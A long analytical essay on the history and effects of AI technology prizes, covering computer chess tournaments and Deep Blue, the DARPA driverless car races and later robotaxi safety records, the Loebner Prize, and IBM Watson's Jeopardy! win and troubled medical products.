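In 1970 the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), a professional society for computer scientists, began holding an annual chess tournament for programs. According to Wall (2020), in *CHESS x.x Chess Program*, versions 3.0 to 3.6 of Northwestern University's program won every game they played in the 1970, 1971 and 1972 tournaments. These versions searched selectively, as type B programs do. David Slate and Larry Atkin then decided to write a new program instead of modifying the old one. In a passage quoted in the Chess Programming Wiki's *Chess (Program)*, they say they "dumped selective searching" for a method that looked more primitive. The new full-search program, Chess 4.0, first competed in 1973 and won the tournament with three wins and a draw. Ensmenger says that Chess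 4.0 won the first titles and that researchers then almost completely abandoned type B, but the earlier versions had won those titles, and type B was still winning when its most successful programmers gave it up.

A selective program will sometimes discard the right move before examining it, and one such mistake can lose a game. *A Short History of Computer Chess* (Marsland, 1990) says that Cray Blitz began with selective search, but its developers found that the time saved was often not worth the risk. They switched to full search when they got a faster computer, and won the 1983 world computer championship. Marsland also describes the 1980 championship, which the Bell Labs machine Belle won in a play-off, as perhaps the best evidence so far that deeper search could make up for a lack of chess knowledge. Some programs still used selective search, including Awit, a type B program from the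 University of Alberta that tied for second in 1983.

Adding human knowledge could even make a program worse. In *The Current and Future Role of Chess in Artificial Intelligence* (Levinson, Hsu and colleagues, 1991), the record of a conference panel, Feng-hsiung Hsu described asking strong players to improve the scoring formula of his machine, Deep Thought. Several rounds of changes brought no significant improvement, and some made it play worse.

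The tournaments rewarded a kind of reliability. A game lasts about forty moves and a single blunder can lose it, so a tournament is a broader test than the one flight that won the Kremer prize. But the tournaments did not measure how a program found its moves. In 1958 the AI pioneers Allen Newell and Herbert Simon had said that a chess program should make good moves for the right reasons, because they wanted to learn about human thought.

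### The prize and Deep Blue

The Fredkin Prize had three tiers. The first was $5,000 for a program that reached the level of a chess master. The Chess Programming Wiki says that Belle, built by Ken Thompson and Joe Condon, won it in 1983, when it became the first program to earn the US Chess Federation's master title. The second tier was $10,000 for the first computer to reach a grandmaster rating. Deep Thought, which Hsu and other students had built at Carnegie Mellon University, won it for its play in 1988. Time magazine reported that within two weeks Deep Thought had won a championship in Florida, beaten the Danish grandmaster Bent Larsen and tied for first place in a Californian tournament. The third tier was $100,000 for beating the world champion. The Los Angeles Times article *IBM Deep Blue Team Gets $100,000 Prize* reported in 1997 that Hsu, Murray Campbell and Joseph Hoane would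 share it.

By then Hsu and Campbell were working at IBM, where Deep Thought had grown into Deep Blue, a supercomputer with 30 processors and 480 custom chess chips that examined 200 million positions a second. It lost a match to the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1996, and won the rematch in May 1997 by 3.5 to 2.5. The rematch paid $700,000 to the winner and $400,000 to the loser, far more than Fredkin's prize, and IBM had spent millions on the machine.

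In August 1997, Peterson reported in Science News that researchers were keen to see Deep Blue play more games, against Kasparov and others, so that they could judge it properly. They never got the chance, and the six games the 1997 machine had played, all against Kasparov, were too few for an Elo rating. Ensmenger says that IBM took the machine apart immediately, but AI Business' *25 Years Ago Today* says that it retired some months after the match and that one of its two towers is now in the Smithsonian. The prize was for winning one match, so it gave IBM no reason to keep the machine running. Ensmenger also complains that IBM never revealed the machine's workings to the satisfaction of researchers. This seems a little unfair, since Hsu published a description of the chips in 1999 and Campbell and colleagues published a longer account of the system in 2002.

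The prize money probably did not bring Deep Blue into existence. EBSCO's *Deep Blue Beats Kasparov in Chess* says that Hsu set out to win the Fredkin Prize when he started designing chess machines as a doctoral student. His own account, *IBM's Deep Blue Chess Grandmaster Chips* (Hsu, 1999), mentions another aim, to see what would happen if someone made a machine like Belle a thousand times faster. IBM hired him and Campbell in 1989 because it saw the publicity value of beating the champion. The Computer History Museum's *Endgame* also says that the prospect of recognition drew IBM in. This fits the evidence from the Victorian farm shows, where medals attracted entrants and larger purses did not.

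The goal of building a computer chess champion was much older than the prize. In 1958 Newell and Simon predicted that a computer would be champion within ten years. In 1968 the Scottish player David Levy bet four computer scientists that no program would beat him in a match within ten years, and he won the bet in 1978. Someone would probably have built a champion without Fredkin's money, though perhaps a few years later.

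### What the critics say it cost

A month after the match, *Science* published *AI as Sport*, McCarthy's (1997) review of a book on Deep Blue and Kasparov. McCarthy wrote that computer chess had developed as genetics might have if geneticists had spent their time since 1910 "breeding racing Drosophila". He said this would have produced some science, but mostly very fast fruit flies. He named three things human players do that he thought programs would need to do to solve problems harder than chess.

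- People consider only the promising moves. Early programs did this too, until their authors turned to searching everything. McCarthy dates the change to about 1969, which is four years too early for the Northwestern program. He also notes that Deep Blue did some selection deep in its search.
- People reason by analogy. An early Soviet program could recognise that a move was bad because a similar move had failed in a similar position, and it skipped that move unless something relevant had changed. Later programs dropped the idea and, he wrote, spent most of their time rejecting the same moves millions of times over.
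- People divide the board into parts, such as the king's side and the queen's side, analyse each more or less separately and then consider how they interact. Early programs had not managed this either. McCarthy imagined chess on a board 8 squares by 32, on which people would play almost as well as usual and existing programs would be unable to search deeply.

Others had noticed the neglect before him. On the 1991 panel Tony Marsland, a chess programmer, said that nobody had significantly improved the Soviet method in 15 years or even tried a simple form of it in a serious program. Jonathan Schaeffer called most work on chess programs engineering rather than science. He said that because faster programs played better, people spent their time making a move generator 10% faster instead of working on long-term projects such as programs that learn. He also predicted that existing methods would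 not beat the world champion in a match for a long time, but they did so six years later. The tournament programmers had better judged how close their goal was, although his complaint was that researchers learned very little about AI by pursuing it.

Ensmenger extends the charge to the whole field, arguing that minimax came to dominate AI research in the mid-twentieth century and drew researchers away from more widely applicable ideas, much as work on fruit flies steered geneticists towards inheritance and away from embryology. Genetics recovered when researchers brought wild flies into the laboratory and took their questions outside it, but he thinks computer chess never made a similar recovery.

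Ensmenger's evidence is mostly about the 1970s. Slate and Atkin gave up selective search seven years before the Fredkin Prize existed. All he says about the prize itself is that it "would only accelerate this narrow focus", and he gives no count of researchers or projects before and after 1980 to show that it did. If anything steered the research, it was a public target with annual tournaments. McCarthy made a similar point in a 1989 draft, *Making Computer Chess More Scientific*, where he blamed the tournament calendar for limiting programmers' plans to one to three years. He also blamed the market for chess machines, because both sport and commerce encouraged people to keep their improvements secret.

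Chess also may not have taken much money or effort away from the rest of AI. It was never well funded. McCarthy recalled persuading a manager at DARPA, the US military's research agency, that a student's chess thesis was worthwhile, but the manager asked that the student not acknowledge DARPA's support. Many chess programmers were hobbyists who might not have done any other AI research. The study of human chess also continued, though it went unrewarded and had fewer people and much less attention. As a sign of how influential chess became, Ensmenger cites a 1973 paper by Simon and William Chase on how people play, which has more than 981 citations. McCarthy listed several researchers who had used chess to study reasoning, and complained that the book he was reviewing ignored them because they did not compete in tournaments.

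The research that competitive chess neglected was mainly on human-like reasoning. Neither McCarthy nor Ensmenger says that chess drew people away from making AI systems safe. The closest thing to safety work in the critics' complaints is error analysis, which Schaeffer listed among the missing advances. He said nobody understood how search and chess knowledge interacted or what mistakes the combination introduced. Tournaments rewarded programmers for reducing mistakes but not for explaining them.

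### Search outside chess

Defenders of computer chess reply that its methods were useful elsewhere. On the 1991 panel, David Wilkins said that minimax, alpha-beta, other search techniques and ways of building databases of solved positions had spread from chess to the rest of AI, and that this was a good return on so little funding. Even Schaeffer agreed that some of the search methods carried over, and he used them in Chinook, a checkers program that became in effect the world champion. Monty Newborn, who organised many of the tournaments, told Peterson that good ideas had passed from one generation of programs to the next through competition, while bad ones "fizzled out". Marsland wanted researchers on language and theorem proving to adopt similar direct contests, because twenty years of chess championships had shown clearly which methods worked.

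Go was the obvious test of this defence because a position can allow up to 361 moves, too many for full search to work. In 1997 the best Go programs were still far below champions, and McCarthy thought they would need to divide the board as people do. AlphaGo, the program that finally beat a top professional, instead used one neural network to suggest promising moves and another to judge positions. This was closer to Shannon's type B than to Deep Blue, but its makers used machine learning rather than the study of human reasoning that McCarthy had wanted. Chess programs have also moved partway back towards type B. The Chess Programming Wiki's *Claude Shannon* describes most current ones as nearer to type A but with some selective features. Work on selective search therefore continued, though the tournaments may have delayed it.

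McCarthy wanted to keep chess contests but change what they measured. His review proposed tournaments with severe limits on computation, such as one second per move on a single model of personal computer. Teams would not be able to win by buying faster machines, so they would have to make better use of each calculation. The ARC Prize has since limited computation for a similar reason. The 1989 draft had suggested another version, in which judges would set difficult positions and compare how many positions each program examined before finding the answer.

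Either rule would still have allowed some of the old habits. Under a time limit, a team could still gain by making its move generator 10% faster. Counting positions would remove that advantage but favour programs that do a great deal of work on each position. Wilkins, drawing on ideas from the researcher Barney Pell, suggested that the organisers invent a new game on a chessboard and give the programs its rules only when the match began, so that nobody could spend years tuning a scoring formula to it.

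## The DARPA driverless car races

DARPA held races for driverless vehicles in 2004 and 2005. Teams knew the course would cross the Mojave Desert but learned the route only two hours before the start, so it worked as a hidden test, much like the safeguard Wilkins proposed for chess. A third race, through a mock town, followed in 2007. Advocates of prizes cite these races more than any others, and companies that veterans of the races helped found now run driverless taxis in several American cities.

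Congress had set a goal for a third of the armed forces' ground combat vehicles to be unmanned by 2015. By 2002, according to Scientific American's *Innovations from a Robot Rally*, more than a decade of military funding had produced only a few slow, clumsy prototypes, so the Pentagon let DARPA try a prize.

### Rules and results

| | 2004 | 2005 | 2007 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Course | 142 miles of desert | 132 miles of desert | about 53 miles of streets on a former air base |
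| Time limit | 10 hours | 10 hours | 6 hours |
| Prizes | $1 million | $2 million | $2 million, $1 million and $500,000 |
| Teams applying | 106 | 195 | 89 |
| Cars starting | 15 | 23 | 11 |
| Cars finishing | 0 | 5 | 6 |

Carnegie Mellon University's car, Sandstorm, went furthest in 2004, covering 7.32 miles according to *Tournaments with a Standard* (2024), a paper on the theory of contests. Another car hit a fence, one went into reverse when it reached some sagebrush, and some never moved. Nobody won any money, because the only prize in an early draft of DARPA's *Rules* was for finishing. The draft also promised no government contract. But more than 100 teams had applied when DARPA expected about six, and it doubled the prize money.

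Nineteen months later, all but one of the starters went farther than any car had in 2004. Stanford University's car, Stanley, won in 6 hours and 53 minutes, about 11 minutes ahead of Sandstorm. The last of the five finishers, a large truck called TerraMax, needed a second day and missed the time limit. DARPA had told the teams that an ordinary pickup truck could physically cover the course, so the contest was mostly about software. The rules also made the race somewhat easier by having officials stop the slower car when another caught up, so no car had to overtake a moving vehicle.

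The 2007 race added traffic and traffic laws. Cars had to merge into moving traffic, wait their turn at four-way stops, park between other cars, and turn around and find another route at a roadblock. DARPA put 30 cars with professional drivers on the course and gave each team its list of destinations five minutes before its start. Route Fifty's *CMU team takes charge at Urban Challenge* (2007) reported that about 150 officials judged the cars against the California Driver Handbook. Infractions counted alongside time. Carnegie Mellon's Boss won, 19 minutes ahead of Stanford's Junior. Three of the six finishers needed no human help. The only collision between robots happened at very low speed. The course had no pedestrians or traffic lights.

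### How the winning cars drove

*Stanley* (Thrun, Montemerlo and colleagues, 2006) describes the car that won the 2005 race, a Volkswagen with five laser range finders on its roof to measure the ground ahead. The software divided the ground into a grid and marked a square as blocked if two nearby measurements differed too much in height. On a rough road the car pitched, and an error of less than half a degree in its estimated tilt could make flat ground look like an obstacle. At first the software marked 12.6% of drivable ground as blocked. The team noticed that the error grew with the time between two measurements, so they changed the test to account for that time and tuned it on stretches that a human had driven. This reduced the share of drivable ground marked as blocked to 0.002%.

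Stanley's lasers had a range of about 22 metres, which was enough for driving at 25 miles an hour. To go faster, Stanley used a camera with a range of up to 70 metres. Its software learned the colours of the ground that the lasers had just found safe and looked for the same colours further ahead. When the surface changed from tarmac to grass, the software relearned the colours in under a second. The camera could only slow the car, not steer it, because a change of colour is often harmless. Thrun and colleagues estimate that without the camera Stanley would have taken about 7 hours and 5 minutes, and might have lost to Sandstorm.

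Boss had to plan around moving obstacles. *Autonomous Driving in Urban Environments* (Urmson, Anhalt and colleagues, 2008) describes three layers of software. The top layer chose the streets, and the middle layer decided when to change lanes and whose turn it was at a junction. The bottom layer generated possible paths for the next stretch of road, scored each on smoothness and on its distance from obstacles and from the middle of the lane, and steered the car along the best one.

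When no path worked, Boss tried to reach spots further along the lane, then backed up for another look, then turned round. If it had not moved a metre in five minutes, it picked a nearby spot more or less at random and tried to drive there. In one qualifying run it mistook dust from its own wheels for an obstacle, and drove back and forth for about a minute until it determined that nothing was there. Urmson and colleagues describe this ability to recover as a key element of the win.

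### Would driverless cars have come anyway?

People from the races went on to develop driverless cars in industry. In 2009 Larry Page, one of Google's founders, asked Sebastian Thrun, who had led the Stanford team, to start a driverless car project. According to New Equipment Digest, Thrun's first hires were all veterans of the 2007 race, including Chris Urmson from the Boss team. Carmakers were then cutting research to survive the recession, and General Motors, Boss's main corporate sponsor, went bankrupt that year. By October 2010 Google's cars had driven 140,000 miles on public roads with a human ready to take over. The writer Brad Templeton said in *Google robocar breakthrough* that this had come sooner than he and many others had predicted. R&D World also traces the driverless taxi companies Cruise and Zoox to people from the races, and Torc's *14 years after the DARPA Urban Challenge*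 traces that company to the team that came third in 2007.

Equipment spread too. Team DAD, which stopped after 26 miles in 2005, had built a rotating sensor with 64 lasers that scanned in every direction. One of its leaders, David Hall, ran Velodyne, which went on to sell the sensor. Boss and several of its rivals carried one in 2007. Team DAD won nothing, but its car may therefore have contributed as much to the industry as the car that won the $2 million.

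It is harder to say how much of this the prize caused. Thrun and colleagues themselves cite research cars that had produced impressive results in traffic in the 1990s, and computers and sensors were improving anyway. But Urmson and colleagues say that experts in 2002 agreed that existing research programmes could not meet Congress's goal. Anthony Levandowski's career is probably the best evidence that the prize made a difference. Like MacCready with his aircraft, he was an outsider, and no agency would have thought of giving him a grant. He entered a self-driving motorcycle in 2004, and IEEE Spectrum's *GhostRider the Self-Driving Motorcycle That Launched Anthony Levandowski* credits it with making his name in robotics. He later built Google's first self-driving car.

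The 2007 race is weaker evidence for prizes than the 2005 one. In 2005, teams could not charge their expenses to a government contract, but Urmson and colleagues acknowledge a DARPA contract that supported their work on Boss for the 2007 race. Companies also contributed money and staff for their own reasons, as Volkswagen did for Stanley. The 2005 race cost DARPA $7.8 million to run, in addition to the prize (DARPA, 2006).

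Sigurdson's study, the only one to compare contestants with people who did not race, found wider collaboration among contestants but could not determine whether the races made driverless cars arrive sooner. They probably did, by a few years. Google had the money and interest to hire university roboticists without any race, but it would have had a harder time knowing whom to hire or whether the idea was ready.

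### One success and many trials

Stanley needed to finish the course once, but a car that carries the public has to avoid serious failure over millions of journeys. A clean record is weak evidence that it will unless the record is very long.

Suppose that a system fails on any one trial with probability *p*, and that the trials are independent. The chance that it gets through *n* trials without failing is (1 − *p*)^*n*. If *p* were large, a clean record would be very unlikely. The usual 95% bound is the value of *p* at which a clean record would happen only 5% of the time:

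(1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05.

Taking logarithms gives *n*·ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is almost exactly −3. For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is very close to −*p*, so

*p* ≈ 3/*n*.

After 100 trials without a failure, the data support a failure rate of no more than about 3%. This estimate assumes that the system and its conditions stay the same, so strictly speaking a major software update restarts the count.

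If each mile is treated as a trial, Stanley's 132-mile race supports a rate of no more than one serious failure every 44 miles. In testing, Thrun and colleagues counted a failure whenever a human had to take over. Stanley went about one mile between failures in December 2004 and 20 miles in July 2005. It had no failures in its last 418 test miles before the qualifying rounds, which supports a tighter limit of one failure every 139 miles.

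The race was also a test of the best of 23 cars. A car that fails every 44 miles on average has a 5% chance of finishing a 132-mile course, but if 23 such cars start, there is about a 69% chance that at least one finishes. The five finishers in 2005 were almost certainly more reliable than that, but a sponsor who pays for the first success will often get a success from a field of unreliable machines.

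In *Driving to Safety* (2016), Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation calculated that a driverless fleet would have to cover 275 million miles without a death to support the claim that its death rate was below that of American drivers, 1.09 per 100 million miles. That distance is more than two million times the length of the 2005 course, and a hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would take twelve and a half years to cover it. Measuring the fleet's death rate to within 20%, instead of just showing that it was below the human rate, would take 8.8 billion miles. Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers could not prove their cars safe by test driving alone before selling them.

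### The record of the driverless fleets

Google's project became a separate company, Waymo, in 2016 and opened driverless rides to the public in Phoenix in October 2020. By the end of September 2025, its cars had covered 127 million miles without a driver. Waymo reported 91% fewer crashes causing serious injury or death than human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same cities, and 80% fewer crashes causing any injury. Injuries are much more common than deaths, so a fleet can establish its injury rate with far fewer miles than its death rate. By Kalra and Paddock's method, 3.9 million miles without an injury would be enough.

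The comparison depends on how Waymo estimates the human crash rate. Its researchers start from police reports, then adjust for the many minor crashes those reports miss and for the kinds of road the cars use. Insurance claims avoid some of these problems. The insurer Swiss Re, working with Waymo, compared claims over 25.3 million driverless miles with claims against human drivers in the same areas. It found 88% fewer property damage claims and 92% fewer injury claims for the driverless cars. Waymo took part in both studies, but a modest error in the human crash rate could not explain differences this large.

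The record on deaths was inconclusive in 2025. Even with no deaths, Waymo's 127 million miles would support only the conclusion that the rate was below 2.4 per 100 million miles, about twice the national average for human drivers. At least two fatal crashes had involved Waymo cars, and in both another vehicle ran into the Waymo. But the fleet covered about 31 million miles in the summer of 2025, and at that pace it would pass 300 million by early 2027.

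Google and later outside investors paid for these miles without the incentive of a prize. They did so because they expected to sell rides, and passengers will not get into a car they think might kill them. In 2024 Waymo raised $5.6 billion in a single round, roughly a thousand times the prize money DARPA paid out over all three races. Regulators added pressure. California requires permits for driverless cars, and since 2021 the federal road safety agency has required companies to report crashes.

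Cruise shows how much one failure can harm a driverless car company. In October 2023 one of its cars in San Francisco hit a woman whom a human-driven car had knocked into its path, and dragged her about 20 feet. California suspended its driverless permits within weeks. Cruise's owner, General Motors, had spent more than $10 billion on it and stopped funding its taxis in December 2024. By contrast, Stanley lost only a little time in the 2005 race when it swerved four times to avoid obstacles that did not exist and once drove briefly on a bank of earth.

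### Did the races hold reliability back?

The races would have delayed work on reliability only if they had attracted people who would otherwise have been doing it, and there is no sign that they did. DARPA says the teams included many students and hobbyists, and 160 of the 195 applicants in 2005 were new to the contest. Before the races, very few groups had a car worth testing over thousands of miles.

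The races may have made the remaining problem look smaller than it was. DARPA told Congress in 2006 that they showed "conclusively" that driverless vehicles could cross rough terrain at useful speeds and distances, though it added that safe driving in all environments remained a challenge. The armed forces fell far short of their 2015 goal. AI100's *What are the most inspiring open grand challenge problems?*, written by an expert panel in 2021, listed the accident-avoiding car among challenges that researchers had fully or significantly solved. That was premature, since Waymo's driverless service then operated only around Phoenix. If such optimism had an effect, though, it was to attract money, some of which paid for the long testing.

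The races also rewarded reliability, up to a point. Because the courses were long, teams had to find rare faults. Urmson and colleagues tested Boss against more than 250 driving situations and ran it for six hours at a time. The long runs exposed a two-millimetre cut in a wire, which could have stopped the car in the race. In the earlier model's terms, *k* was negative, because work on reliability also helped a team win.

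Once a car could finish the course, the prize gave its team no reason to improve it further. Stanford's team had a radar that detected large obstacles such as abandoned vehicles very well, but the radar's software sometimes stalled a computer. During the qualifying rounds, the team judged that their car, Stanley, was unlikely to meet such an obstacle at high speed, and left the radar out. That was sensible for a single race on a closed desert course, but a car on public roads will sooner or later meet a stopped vehicle at speed. Urmson and colleagues wrote in 2008 that their test situations would probably not be enough for a car on sale to the public, because it was too easy to "teach to the test", and they called checking such a car an unsolved problem. DARPA never offered a prize for solving it, and Urmson went to Google in 2009.

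## The Loebner Prize and Watson on Jeopardy!

Conversation has no clear winner, unlike a chess game or DARPA's car races, so the sponsor of a language contest has to find another way to decide who did well. The Loebner Prize had members of the public chat with programs and say which seemed human. IBM entered its question-answering system, Watson, in the television quiz Jeopardy!, where the right answers were already known.

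### Passing for a person

In 1950 the mathematician Alan Turing suggested that a machine should count as intelligent if people who questioned it by text, on any subject they liked, could not tell it from a human. Hugh Loebner, a New York theatre equipment manufacturer, offered $100,000 for the first program to pass such a test and a smaller annual prize for the most human-seeming entry. *Lessons from a Restricted Turing Test* (Shieber, 1994) describes the first contest, held in Boston in November 1991, where Shieber was a referee.

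The organising committee knew that no program could pass Turing's test, so it made the test easier. Each entrant chose a single topic, and the judges had to stick to it and talk naturally, without "trickery or guile". The committee recruited ten judges through a newspaper advertisement, choosing people with no special knowledge of computing. Each judge spent about seven minutes typing to each of six programs and two humans, ranked all eight from least to most human, and drew a line between those that seemed to be programs and those that seemed to be humans. The program with the best average rank won $1,500. The National Science Foundation and the Sloan Foundation gave $80,000 towards the event.

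On average the judges ranked both humans above all the programs, but five of the ten thought the winning program was a person. Its author, Joseph Weintraub, had borrowed a trick from ELIZA, a 1965 program that turned the user's sentences back into questions by swapping the pronouns. His cleverest move was to choose "whimsical conversation" as his topic, because nonsense that would expose a program discussing burgundy can pass for whimsy. When Shieber asked Weintraub how he would have unmasked the program, he suggested typing gibberish and seeing whether it came back later, which the rules did not allow. Three judges mistook Cynthia Clay, who was answering questions about Shakespeare, for a computer. One of them thought no human could know that much, which shows that a contest that rewards seeming human can penalise knowledge.

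Shieber argued that a technology prize needs a clear purpose and a goal just beyond what is currently possible. The first Kremer prize had both, since the science behind human-powered flight already existed and the prize brought people into a neglected field. He then imagined a similar prize set up in 1492 and awarded every year for the highest human-powered flight. A man with springs on his shoes wins the first contest. A year is too short to invent the wing, so the other contestants build bigger springs, and after 25 years the organisers announce that flight has made little progress. People studying birds and anatomy have learned a lot by then, but none of it would have won the contest. Robert Epstein, who organised the 1991 Loebner contest, similarly announced afterwards that little had changed since ELIZA. In 1992 only three programs entered, and Weintraub won again.

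Loebner replied in the journal that had published Shieber's criticism. He wrote that people had discussed Turing's test for decades but nobody had formally tried it. He thought a guaranteed annual award would keep people entering, that weak early winners would encourage better rivals, and that anyone with a long-term plan could enter when ready. Even springs might have been worth studying, he argued, because the work could have produced the concepts of stress and strain sooner and made coaches more comfortable for passengers like Mozart, who complained about his ride to Vienna in 1781.

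The later contests mostly support Shieber. Weintraub won four of the first five, including the 1995 contest, when the organisers dropped the limit on topics. *Human-Computer Conversation* reports that the 1997 winner, CONVERSE, produced strong opinions about a couple whom President Clinton had welcomed to the White House the night before. The contest last ran in 2019, and nobody won the $100,000. Six years later, Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen had judges chat by text with a person and a program at the same time for five minutes. The judges picked OpenAI's GPT-4.5 as the human 73% of the time when the researchers told it to act like a shy young person, and much less often without that instruction. Acting still helped, but GPT-4.5 could hold the conversation because it was a neural network trained on enormous amounts of text, a method that owed nothing to the annual contest.

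The Loebner Prize can't have drawn many researchers away from other work, because few of them entered. Shieber says that almost all the early contestants were amateurs. Victorian farm shows attracted manufacturers because a medal impressed customers, but a Loebner medal impressed nobody whom professional researchers needed to impress. Marvin Minsky, another of AI's founders, offered a mock prize to anyone who could get Loebner to stop, and Loebner thanked him for becoming a co-sponsor. Loebner (2001) recalled that his prize committee had resigned en masse. By the time Salon (2003) covered the contest, AI researchers had long stopped treating the Turing test as a serious goal.

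Shieber thought that any test easy enough for the programs of the day, not only the Loebner Prize, would reward tricks. His example was the DARPA-sponsored Message Understanding Conferences, where entrants had drifted from analysing language towards spotting keywords. He wanted a recognition prize for important discoveries instead. IBM's quiz project gives some evidence on whether he was right about restricted tests.

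### How Watson answered a clue

IBM wanted a successor to Deep Blue. The project's leader wrote in a set of slides that its aims included scientific advances, usefulness to IBM's customers and capturing the public imagination with "The Next Deep Blue" (Ferrucci, 2010). The company chose *Jeopardy!*, an American quiz show in which three contestants race to press a buzzer after the host reads a clue. A right answer adds the clue's value to the contestant's score, while a wrong one subtracts it and lets the other two try to answer.

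Suppose a contestant has probability *p* of being right on a clue worth *v* dollars. The expected gain from answering is

*p·v* − (1 − *p*)·*v* = (2*p* − 1)·*v*,

which is positive only if *p* is more than one half. Contestants also have to think about their rivals and the state of the game, but in general someone who is 40% sure should keep quiet. If wrong answers cost nothing, the best policy would be to buzz at every clue. The rules of *Jeopardy!* therefore rewarded one part of reliability, a system's ability to judge its own chances of being right.

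*Building Watson* (Ferrucci, Brown and colleagues, 2010) explains how Watson's software, DeepQA, worked. One of its examples is the clue "He was presidentially pardoned on September 8, 1974".

1. DeepQA analyses the clue to find what kind of answer it needs. Here the word "he" points to a man. It splits more complicated clues into parts and works on each.
2. It searches a stored collection of encyclopedias, dictionaries, news articles and other texts, with no internet connection, and extracts several hundred candidate answers. These include Nixon and Ford. If the right answer is missing at this point, the system cannot recover, and it was among the top 250 candidates for about 85% of clues.
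3. Quick, cheap tests reduce the list to roughly 100.
4. It searches again with each candidate added to the clue, and finds the sentence "Ford pardoned Nixon on Sept. 8, 1974". More than 50 scoring programs then assess the evidence. One that counts shared words gives Ford and Nixon nearly the same score. Another compares grammatical structure, and favours Nixon because he received the pardon. Others check dates and places. For a clue about a man who became a tax collector in Andalusia in 1594, a date check rules out Thoreau, who was born in 1817, and leaves Cervantes.
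5. It merges duplicates, such as "Abraham Lincoln" and "Honest Abe". A statistical model trained on old clues with known answers then weighs the scores, ranks the candidates and estimates the probability that the top one is right.
6. It uses that probability and the state of the game to decide whether to buzz.

Looking answers up directly in a database worked for fewer than 2% of clues, because the subjects were so varied. The early software took two hours to answer one question on a single processor. IBM spread the work over more than 2,500 processor cores and cut the time to three to five seconds.

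### Precision and the match

Ferrucci and colleagues judged the system by its *precision*, the share of attempted clues it got right, measured at a given share of clues attempted. A system with a higher confidence threshold attempts fewer clues and should get a larger share of them right. They give the example of two systems that would each get 40% right if they attempted every clue. The first system's confidence scores are unrelated to whether its answers are right, so its precision stays at 40% however few clues it attempts. The second system's scores perfectly separate right answers from wrong ones, so its precision is 80% if it attempts only the half of the clues with the highest scores.

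| | Clues attempted | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| IBM's previous system, after four weeks' adaptation | 5% | 47% |
| The same system, answering everything | 100% | 13% |
| DeepQA, end of 2008 | 70% | about 70% |
| DeepQA, 2010 | 70% | about 85% |
| Typical winning contestants | 40–50% | 85–95% |
| Ken Jennings, during 74 straight wins | 62% | 92% |

The human figures count only clues on which the contestant beat two rivals to the buzzer, so the comparison is rough. A core team of about 20 people took roughly three years and ran more than 5,500 experiments to reach the 2010 figure. By then the system was winning 64% of practice games against former contestants.

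According to Ferrucci (2013), the project took almost four years and ended on 14 January 2011, when Watson played Jennings and another champion, Brad Rutter, at IBM's research laboratory. In the broadcast a month later, Watson finished with $77,147 to Jennings's $24,000 and Rutter's $21,600. It won $1 million, which IBM gave to charity. Contestants cannot pass on the last clue of a game, and in one game Watson answered that clue with Toronto when the category was US cities. It lost only the $947 it had bet.

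Before the match, Ferrucci and colleagues had warned that one or two games would be a poor measure of how well the system answered questions, since so much depends on a few large bets. They tested it on more than 2,000 clues it had not seen, which is a much better test. The results also show that Watson was far from dependable. At 85% precision on 70% of clues, it would answer 70 clues out of 100 and get about ten of them wrong. That error rate is acceptable in a quiz show but not in an adviser to a doctor.

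### Watson in medicine

According to IEEE Spectrum's *IBM’s Dr. Watson Will See You...Someday*, 15 million people watched Watson win, and IBM soon began selling the technology to hospitals. Vuori (2023), a business-school case study, recounts claims by senior managers and the media that Watson would soon diagnose better than the sharpest doctors. Ferrucci, who left IBM in 2012, had advised against promising too much. In 2021 he told *The New York Times* that he had explained to colleagues at IBM that Watson found patterns in words for a trivia game and might fail a second-grade reading test. He recalled that they listened politely, but that his explanation did not suit the marketing.

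In that year the MD Anderson Cancer Center in Houston began building an "Oncology Expert Advisor" with IBM. According to the university's audit, quoted in IT Pro's *University of Texas pulls plug on IBM Big Data project* (2017), the system was meant to analyse the records of patients with leukaemia and lung cancer, advise on their care and match them with clinical trials. The auditors found that the hospital had spent $62.1 million and sidestepped the university's purchasing rules, The Cancer Letter's *Lynda Chin’s abandoned $62 million IBM Watson collaboration didn’t follow standard procedures* (2017) reported. Doctors never used the system on patients. The hospital had changed its patient record software and, as OPEN MINDS's *University Of Texas Ends Cancer Collaboration Project With IBM* notes, nobody had updated the adviser to work with it. Because the audit was about purchasing, it is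 good evidence that the hospital managed the project badly but weak evidence about the quality of the software.

The evidence is more direct for Watson for Oncology, a separate product that IBM developed with the Memorial Sloan Kettering Cancer Center in New York. The medical news site Stat investigated it in 2017, and Scientific American republished the findings in *IBM Pitched Its Watson Supercomputer as a Revolution in Cancer Care*. Watson's treatment advice came from human trainers, who had told it how to treat patients with particular characteristics, and not from its own analysis of medical data. Hospitals were therefore getting a different kind of system from the one on Jeopardy!, which searched a large body of text and weighed the evidence itself. IBM's managers replied that the product was in its infancy, was improving quickly and saved doctors time.

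A year later Stat obtained slides that Andrew Norden, then IBM Watson Health's deputy chief health officer, had presented inside the company in the summer of 2017. They recorded "multiple examples of unsafe and incorrect treatment recommendations". In one case described by Gizmodo, a 65-year-old man had lung cancer and severe bleeding, and Watson recommended a drug that carries a warning about fatal haemorrhage. Memorial Sloan Kettering said it believed the case was a test and not a real patient, and Morris (2018), in *Some Cancer Treatment Recommendations From IBM’s Watson Were Unsafe, Report Finds*, notes that no patients came to harm. According to the slides, the errors arose because the trainers had used a few invented cases instead of real patient data, and the opinions of a few specialists (Becker's Hospital Review, *IBM’s Watson recommended ‘unsafe and incorrect’ cancer treatments,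 STAT report finds*).

The quiz team could check each week whether a change had improved the system by testing it on thousands of old clues with agreed answers, but the cancer product had no comparable test. IBM had discontinued the product by 2021, and in January 2022 it agreed to sell its health data and analytics business to the investment firm Francisco Partners. According to press reports, the price was more than $1 billion, compared with the roughly $4 billion IBM had spent buying health companies.

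### Did the show mislead people, or misdirect research?

In *It's Not a Game* (MIT Technology Review, 2011), published two months after the broadcast, the computer scientist Jaron Lanier argued that the show misled people. IBM had given its software a name and a voice and set it against humans, which implied that machine and human thinking were already comparable. Viewers saw no other software to compare it with. When Stephen Wolfram, who had launched a rival question-answering service, typed *Jeopardy!* clues into ordinary search engines, the top result often contained the answer. Lanier acknowledged that finding the right page is easier than giving the right answer, but the experiment made Watson look less extraordinary than it had on television. He preferred DARPA's driverless vehicle races because they set machines against each other and showed the public the state of the art.

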